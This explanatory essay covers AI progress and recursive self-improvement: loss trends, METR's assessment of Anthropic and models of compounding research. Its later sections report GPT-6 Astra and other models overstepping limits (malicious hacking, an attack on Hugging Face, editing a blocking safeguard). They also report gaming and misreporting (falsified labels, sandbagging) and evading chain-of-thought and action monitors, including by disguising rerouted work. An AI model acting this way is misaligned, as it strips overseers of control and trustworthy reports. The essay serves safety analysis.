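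Naam is right that an agent with a 27-hour horizon on benchmarks can't be relied on to finish a 27-hour job at OpenAI. But METR's chart can be accurate about benchmark tasks even if agents do much worse on delegated work. Naam's criticism applies better to forecasters who use the chart to predict when AI will automate research, because they need to know how well agents handle vague requests, shared code and ideas that may not work.

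## Is AI progress speeding up, and could the speed-up feed itself?

A laboratory could hand most of its work to agents without its models improving any faster. Two sources of evidence about results appeared in November 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Both show faster progress in 2026, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused it. Whether a speed-up can sustain itself also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

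### Loss and perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes pretraining loss as a measure that AI companies could use to compare their models. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. In his view, most other techniques make use of the intelligence that pretraining produces.

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over a whole test text. Perplexity expresses the same result differently:

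perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2.01, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 0.65, perplexity falls to 1.92. Because most tokens in a computer program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict, a small fall in the average loss can reflect a large improvement on the few hard ones.

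OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Those abilities are hard to predict. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

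### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. From 2022 until February 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate.

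Normally the fall in loss should slow down. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a roughly constant fraction of the loss that better training can still remove. Suppose that fraction is a fifth and the removable loss is 0.50. The first tenfold increase removes 0.10, the next 0.08 and the third 0.064. Gains shrink even if a laboratory multiplies its computing power at a steady rate, so a sevenfold speed-up needs another explanation.

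The explanation may be fairly mundane. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used chips it previously couldn't exploit. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another big training run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the hypothesis to beat.

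The rest of OpenAI's data fits this account well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold figure therefore compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. A company that had improved steadily since 2023 could have reached the same loss today without any speed-up.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If it did not correct for this, longer tokens may have hidden some improvement in 2024, though that alone could not produce a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. If agents wrote some of the code in the sample, newer models might also predict it better because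 similar models wrote it.

OpenAI's loss figures can't show who or what found the improvements. The closest thing to direct evidence is the November interviews, in which Codex got some credit for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. But the break came in February, well before that model, so AI may have done more to prolong the fall in loss than to start it.

### Progress that loss does not capture

Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model series, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss also misses what a model gains by reasoning at length, because writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower it.

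The Epoch Capabilities Index covers both kinds of progress. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 158.6, a rate of about 15 points a year. OpenAI's pretraining was still at a plateau for most of that time.

The index also rose faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI looked for that acceleration in four metrics and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for conditions like these, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. If so, some of the measured acceleration is limited to the kinds of tasks that companies train for.

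On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time in both companies' charts. The levels are hard to compare because a different tokenizer or training regimen changes the score, but the curves may eventually show whether the two companies speed up and slow down together. If Anthropic's loss had no break in trend in early 2026, that would favour an explanation specific to OpenAI.

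### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied finished models, so its results include the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

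METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

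METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On its central estimate, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and is 1.9 times as fast with it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR is much less sure of the 80% figure, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

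Outsiders can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR "found most informative" because it could help other developers go faster. METR did disclose that the redactions affected its findings. But even the people who saw the hidden evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

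The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, the capability index began to rise twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, after the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the same gain from reasoning, a year later.

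This seems like a serious possibility. OpenAI's faster pace lasted long after 2024, when agents could contribute little to research, so Anthropic's continued speed isn't by itself evidence that AI is helping. METR had access to evidence that might rule this explanation out, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumed METR's estimate was correct and worked out what it would mean for Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

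AI progress comes from more computing power and from better software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, any speed-up has to come from software. Doubling the overall rate of progress would then require software to improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.

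Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't increase, the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of the work. Doubling or tripling that speed then takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

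Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain requires agents to take over at least 90% of the work. Claude led only 26% in August, although that share was rising fast and excluded tasks in which Claude only assisted. Agents may also do useful work that no one would otherwise have done, which the formula doesn't count. Even so, the gap is large. Either AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or researchers' work matters more, relative to experiments, than Cotra assumes.

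### The condition for compounding

Cotra warns in the subtitle that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether better AI adds enough research to offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

Let *A* stand for software efficiency. If *A* doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. As an example of how far *A* can rise, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In a standard economic model of research,

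growth rate of *A* = *c* · *I*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *I* is the research input and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if, for instance, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as *A* rises.

With human researchers, *I* grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. Now suppose that agents do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do about twice as much research, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. Absorbing the proportion into *c* gives

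growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β exceeds 1. Below 1 it slows down.

Take λ = 0.6, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With β = 0.4 the ratio is 1.5, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With β = 0.8 the ratio is 0.75, and each takes 15% more:

| | λ/β = 1.5 | λ/β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
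| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Ten doublings, in total | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that an infinite number would fit into less than eight years. That can't literally happen, so one of the exponents would have to change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that growth keeps speeding up without more people or chips. The second case shows how full automation can fail to produce the explosion that Good predicted.

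A laboratory below the threshold could still have a few years of progress that looked much like a takeoff from outside. If switching to agents raised its research input tenfold overnight, the growth rate would rise by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, in either case. With the ratio at 0.75, growth would then slow, but efficiency would have to double ten times, a thousandfold gain, before the growth rate fell back to where it started.

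Growth stays exactly steady only when the ratio is 1, which recalls Yudkowsky's choice between flatlining and "FOOM". But with λ still at 0.6 and a ratio of 0.95 or 1.05, each doubling would take only about 2% more or less time than the last, so it would be years before anyone could tell the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also concludes, using a different model, that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvement is amplifying itself. A doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't put the company above the threshold, even if AI caused all of it.

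### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues review studies from 2024 and 2025 that estimated, from past progress in software and AI, that acceleration would not sustain itself without further feedback from AI into research. This means β is above zero, as it is in industries from farming to semiconductors, but it doesn't show whether λ is larger than β.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made their own rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That is about 0.6 of the required gain, which corresponds to a λ/β of 0.6 in today's partly automated laboratories.

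GPT-5.4 Pro is 8.6 points above GPT-5. If each point raised research productivity by 9%, that gain would have roughly doubled productivity. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to more than triple.

The estimate is rough. Engineers often overestimate their own productivity, which would put the true figure below 9%, but the gain per point also seems to be rising. In a note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration a first draft and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR (2026)).

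METR's later assessment of Anthropic changed the view of at least one specialist, Tom Davidson. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He also argues that even if sceptics are right that AI's labour did not cause the recent speed-up, something made progress easier for the same effort, so the third link must be stronger. That would matter once agents took over the work. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but "far from inevitable".

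I don't think the third link follows quite so easily, however.

A one-off gain, such as the arrival of reasoning models, would speed up progress for a while but would not change how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Compute as the limiting input

The calculation with fixed chips assumes that more research labour is enough. In practice, both the agents and their experiments need chips. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 ideas a month. If agents raise the number of proposals from 2,000 to 20,000, the laboratory can still test only 1,000. It can choose better ideas and design tests that need less compute, but those gains run out. Economists would call ideas and experiments complements in this case. If good judgement can replace most experiments, they are substitutes, and adding agents keeps helping.

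Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were easy to substitute in one of their models, but were strong complements in the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. Past data therefore doesn't settle this question, which is the most important one about the loop.

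If AI's labour has really doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, compute can't be as tight a limit as some economists thought. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Davidson points out that compute could still become the limit later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the compute objection. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so a laboratory with fixed hardware might never discover them. Pachocki has noticed that meaningful progress in algorithms at OpenAI "tends to correlate with access to compute".

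Data could be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Agents are well suited to cleaning data, but a laboratory can remove a garbled page only once, and it is unclear how much of this kind of improvement is left. It is also unclear whether the result holds for much larger models.

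Real laboratories can also buy more chips, and better AI brings in the money to do so. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop through the economy. The loop could relieve a shortage of compute, but expanding factories and power supplies takes much longer than changing code.

### The case for takeoff and the doubts

Pachocki has a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. The loss curve he later published shows that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, which supports his claim about the present speed. In the same post, he suggests that AI could help bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

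His expectation requires less than compounding does, though. OpenAI could keep up its current pace by adding chips until agents do most of its research, even if λ/β were below 1. It would then have automated researchers and very fast progress, but would still have to keep adding hardware to maintain that progress.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, expects "lossy self-improvement". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* accounts for such losses by including in its model the fraction of each gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. Suppose each improvement would lead to 1.5 times as much further improvement without losses. If 80% of each gain survives, the multiplier falls to 1.2 and gains still amplify, but if 60% survives, it falls to 0.9 and they die away. The failed tasks and "AI slop" at OpenAI are examples of these losses, but agents'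 success rates have risen a lot since March, so the surviving fraction may be rising too.

In the same model, improvements that spread between companies can make progress self-amplifying across the industry even when it isn't within any single company, so looking at one laboratory may miss the effect. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the evidence could speed up competitors, which suggests that it takes this kind of spread seriously.

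Naam objected that agents are far less reliable on real work than benchmarks suggest. METR's assessment doesn't contradict him, because unreliable agents can still speed up research a great deal when people catch their mistakes. His evidence is a stronger objection to the fixed-chip calculation, in which agents do everything and no person would notice if an apparent 3% improvement came from a faulty test.

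Salvaggio's doubts rest on the view that much of the recent gain came from tasks a computer can check, and the public evidence fits this. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and OpenAI measured its loss on code. There is little public data on whether AI has improved equally fast at judging which research questions matter.

But Cunningham and colleagues explain that a self-improvement loop could run on narrow abilities alone, if those abilities are the ones that improve AI. Pretraining research is a good candidate because results can be scored automatically. An agent can propose a change, train a small model and check whether the loss falls. Such a loop might make models much better at predicting text but do less for abilities that respond weakly to better algorithms. It might also stall once further improvements depend on choosing new problems instead of lowering a known score.

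## Why does OpenAI treat recursive self-improvement as a safety problem?

A self-improvement loop works best on abilities that a computer can score, and good values are hard to score. OpenAI's models could therefore improve at building their successors faster than the company improves at aligning and monitoring them.

### From a launch post to an admission

In late 2025, OpenAI started a blog for alignment research that was too early or too narrow for a full paper. The opening post, *Hello World*, says the company researches how to safely develop and deploy more capable AI, "and in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement" (RSI). OpenAI added the word "safely" after a reader objected that even the safety researchers seemed to treat RSI as a settled goal. It also added a footnote that calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and says safety research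 could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it nears RSI.

In an earlier statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had already put its best systems nearer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than to 20%. Its approach was to build in stages and study the safety problems at each one. This lets researchers learn from real systems, but they get any warning only after the system that caused it has been built.

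OpenAI gave the subject more weight in its June 2026 policy blueprint, calling RSI "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" because people might lose the ability to understand and guide advanced AI. It also expected RSI to increase the competitive pressure on developers and nations. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz chose to view this positively, though he thought the wording understated the problem.

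On 6 September, OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely and couldn't assume that alignment would keep pace with capabilities. It added that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Three days later, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

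Lehane uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more narrowly than the blueprint did. He sees agents that do several days' worth of research as evidence of progress toward RSI, but not as RSI itself. His view is compatible with OpenAI's research focus on RSI if the company is pursuing automated research under human supervision and stopping short of full autonomy, but OpenAI has not said exactly where supervision ends.

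### Goals, values and unfamiliar situations

Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence comes from a very different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that an AI holds human principles or applies them to new cases as a person would.

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to achieve the goal it is given. It has value alignment if it holds high-level principles and acts reasonably on them, even when its instructions are unclear or someone is trying to mislead it. If a researcher asks for some chips to be freed up for an experiment, an agent with only goal alignment might shut down the program that monitors other agents, since nobody told it not to. One with value alignment would leave the monitor running or ask first. Pachocki says the boundary is blurry, because understanding a goal often means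 working out the values behind it. When he writes about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

Pachocki considers generalisation the fundamental challenge. A model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations that training did not cover, and these become more common as people give smarter models broader tasks in less familiar settings. Models trained today will also interact with many other AI systems. A model's values have to hold whether or not it believes a person is supervising it. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki doubts they will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

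A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute illustrates the difficulty. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into a public software project, in 60 of 499 attempts when the rules did not mention the internet, leaving the limit implied, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly excluded it. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute is unsure whether it would behave the same way in reality.

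### Two ways to teach values

A model rewarded for good behaviour during reinforcement learning can still behave badly in situations that its training did not cover. In the July security incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but still followed a rule against manipulating people.

Developers can also rely on what a model learns in pretraining. They might write training documents that encourage aligned behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters in its existing training text. But further training may weaken the values learned this way. If OpenAI trains the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, the model can learn to adjust its reasoning so that it still sounds good but permits whatever completes the task. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. OpenAI reports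 that in such incidents, models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that concludes its target is fake can attack it without contradicting any principle about harming people.

OpenAI uses both methods, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' coding sessions, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In another test, a warning blocked the obvious way to complete a task. Sol looked for a way round the warning in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built that test after Astra's training finished, so the improvement is some evidence that Astra's values generalise.

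But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### Reading the model's reasoning

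OpenAI can't predict how a model will generalise, so it tries to observe the model. Its main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI usually reads the model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or behaviour.

The method depends on not grading the model's chain of thought during training. OpenAI tries to reward only the result, so the model has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of its reasoning. If a grader punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, and to a lesser extent to stop competitors from training their models on it.

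A monitor can't catch a bad tendency that a model acts on without reasoning in words. But models owe much of their ability to reasoning in words, and a monitor can read that reasoning. It is also useful after an incident. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation of the July incident, said the investigators relied heavily on chains of thought.

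Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on the method less than before. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. The fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI presents as progress may therefore also make its models harder to monitor.

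### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. One sign that it is harder to monitor is that it can better control its chain of thought on request. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer.

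OpenAI also compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Even when nobody asked Astra to hide anything, its reasoning was less revealing than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when the two models reasoned at similar length. Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra was clumsier. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra hid them in conspicuous comments in a web page's code, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

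OpenAI then told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring or copying protected model weights, while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that had access only to the model's reasoning. A sensitive monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught nearly every attempt, but in one case Astra evaded it by describing a change that sent work to an unmonitored server as a permitted test. OpenAI's production monitoring sometimes failed to assign the sabotage the top priority level, which triggers an immediate alert to the security team.

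Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is harder to catch than sabotage. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could evade even monitors built to detect it. A model's actions alone rarely show whether it failed on purpose, so OpenAI depends on the model's reasoning to tell. This matters for RSI because an agent that sandbagged in alignment research could look like one that had tried and failed.

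OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve a separate maths problem secretly, a monitor with the full record always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk is largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a model might reason openly about the innocent parts of a plan and leave out the rest. He compares this to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read, but who can still use it for train schedules as long as it never mentions the revolution.

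Models also seem able to leave more of their reasoning unwritten. The UK institute estimated that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning are about ten times as long as before, though the model may have seen some of the test problems in training.

OpenAI does not know why monitoring got harder so quickly. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and it thinks changes to the model's architecture are not the cause. Mowshowitz suspects that rising capability can't explain the whole decline. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before writing anything, so it does more of its thinking without writing it down. Astra uses a limited amount of it. In response to alarm about this, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's models was "within a factor of two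 of GPT-4". Mowshowitz says everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong about the cause, because a mistake in training or architecture would be easier to fix than a side effect of intelligence.

Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, says that monitors that see both reasoning and actions still work reliably, but that chain-of-thought monitoring has no good substitute. OpenAI researchers are trying to train monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity. Mowshowitz sees no promising backup yet and doubts that chain-of-thought monitoring will still serve its current purpose in a year.

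### How a loop could make this worse

OpenAI argues that alignment may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Anthropic writes that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, it becomes much more important to secure, monitor and shape them. Two further dangers follow from how OpenAI trains and checks its models, although Pachocki's essay does not state them explicitly.

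One reason is that a flaw in one model can pass into the next. If the AI that grades behaviour overlooks some kind of deception, training will reward models that practise it. One of those models may then grade its successor and overlook the same deception. Flaws can also pass through training data that a model writes or training code that it changes.

Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw, and no later generation removes it. After ten generations, the chance that the current model has the flaw is

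1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. If automated alignment researchers remove an existing flaw half the time, the chance instead levels off at about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the risk clearly depends on whether models can repair what they inherit. A model that shares a flaw may be bad at finding it.

The other danger is that people check a shrinking share of the agents' work. By October, agents at OpenAI were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spends two hours a day reviewing, and needs an hour to check each agent-workday, would cover about 35% of that. At 20 agent-workdays a day, the same researcher would cover 10%.

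OpenAI has AI monitors read everything Astra does with tools and alert people when something looks serious, so people see mainly what the monitors flag. Agents that do AI research also work on the systems meant to restrain them. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to deploy an unreviewed emergency change. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra modified the safeguard to allow an exception.

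Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, points out that the risk from a fixed amount of misalignment grows with a model's capabilities. A bad decision that an agent makes once in 10,000 tasks matters more when the task is training the next model than when it is fixing a web page.

### The case for automating alignment research

OpenAI's main reply is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Lehane says the aim is to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control, as well as more capable.

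Pachocki adds that progress on alignment has usually accompanied progress on AI in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to guide training, made early AI assistants both useful and better behaved. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when OpenAI built models that reasoned in words. If this pattern continues, a laboratory that stopped developing stronger models might also miss the next alignment method. But chain-of-thought monitoring is now becoming less effective as reasoning models improve.

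Some evidence also suggests that newer models are more honest researchers. In Apollo's simulated study of AI welfare, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. The UK institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research unprompted. In both tests, however, Astra may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Pachocki sees defence as the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he also fears engineered pathogens and agents that pursue their own objectives by tricking or blackmailing people. He wants aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections, but he says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

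### The objections

Alignment is harder to measure than capability. Pretraining loss gives a research agent a fairly reliable measure of progress, but when the agent tries to improve a model's values, the model may get a perfect score because it recognised the test. Pachocki observes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster, which suggests that automated research will speed up capabilities first. This is an inference from his essay, but OpenAI shares the worry that safety may fall behind.

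Some alignment work does have usable scores. Agents could search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, help monitors catch sabotage more often, or look for the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But an agent could raise such a score without making models safer, which is why Weng wants the evaluator to stay outside the loop. Automating these tasks is still worthwhile, but it doesn't show that agents can decide what makes a good evaluation.

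Mowshowitz considers relying on an automated alignment researcher the worst possible plan for alignment, though perhaps also the only one the world is willing to follow. OpenAI would need to trust its automated researchers before they had solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. It could make this easier by starting with small tasks that people can check and giving the agents more freedom as evidence of their trustworthiness accumulates. That works only if OpenAI can tell whether an agent that fails was trying to succeed or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), which it can't yet do reliably.

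Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's defence argument circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. OpenAI also profits from selling both the models and the protection against them. The argument isn't wholly circular, though, since other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's leading models.

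But the need for defence is a better reason to use current models than to speed up RSI. Pachocki himself writes that there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models already available. A hospital or power company needs time to install the fixes an AI finds. If the next model arrives sooner, attackers may get stronger tools before defenders have finished installing them.

### Improving people and AI together

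Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, think the field has chosen the wrong goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose building AI that gets better at doing research with people rather than on its own. Under this approach, which they call co-improvement, people help the AI become more capable, and the AI improves people's knowledge and research.

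In practice, developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, as they already do for coding. People and AI would work together to choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors, and develop both safety methods and the written principles that guide a model's behaviour. Weston and Foerster want this to produce better research, and contrast it with fully automated "AI scientists" that mainly speed up the production of papers.

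Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster as well as safer. Humans and AI currently have different strengths, so together they should find important new methods sooner than either would alone. People would also have more chances to steer the work at each step, though Weston and Foerster still expect it to lead eventually to a superintelligent system that can improve itself.

Their paper is a position statement, with no experiment comparing the two approaches. OpenAI's current practice already resembles co-improvement in some ways, because researchers choose the questions and often step in during long tasks. But the two sides would measure different things. OpenAI's main success rate for October counts tasks that agents finished unaided. A co-improvement benchmark might instead measure whether a researcher and an agent reached a better result together, and whether the researcher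 understood why it worked.

The proposal is weakest under strong competition. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people in more and more areas, so human participation may eventually slow research down. A company that kept people closely involved could then fall behind one that did not. Human involvement is also of limited use if people can no longer follow the work or read the model's reasoning.

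### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

Pachocki also wants people to remain part of the improvement process, but he doesn't think this is enough. He sees two main options: steering research so that alignment and monitoring get stronger alongside AI, and coordinating to slow development until there is good reason to trust them. He favours combining the two.

He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory for continued development, and wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. Lehane says that if companies can't meet certain standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first.

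This is an unusual position for the chief scientist of a company whose research aims at RSI. It is consistent with Pachocki's competitive argument for RSI if other companies slow down too, but harder to reconcile with that argument if OpenAI slows down alone. He says OpenAI will withhold further scaling by itself if necessary, but he also believes broader measures are needed.

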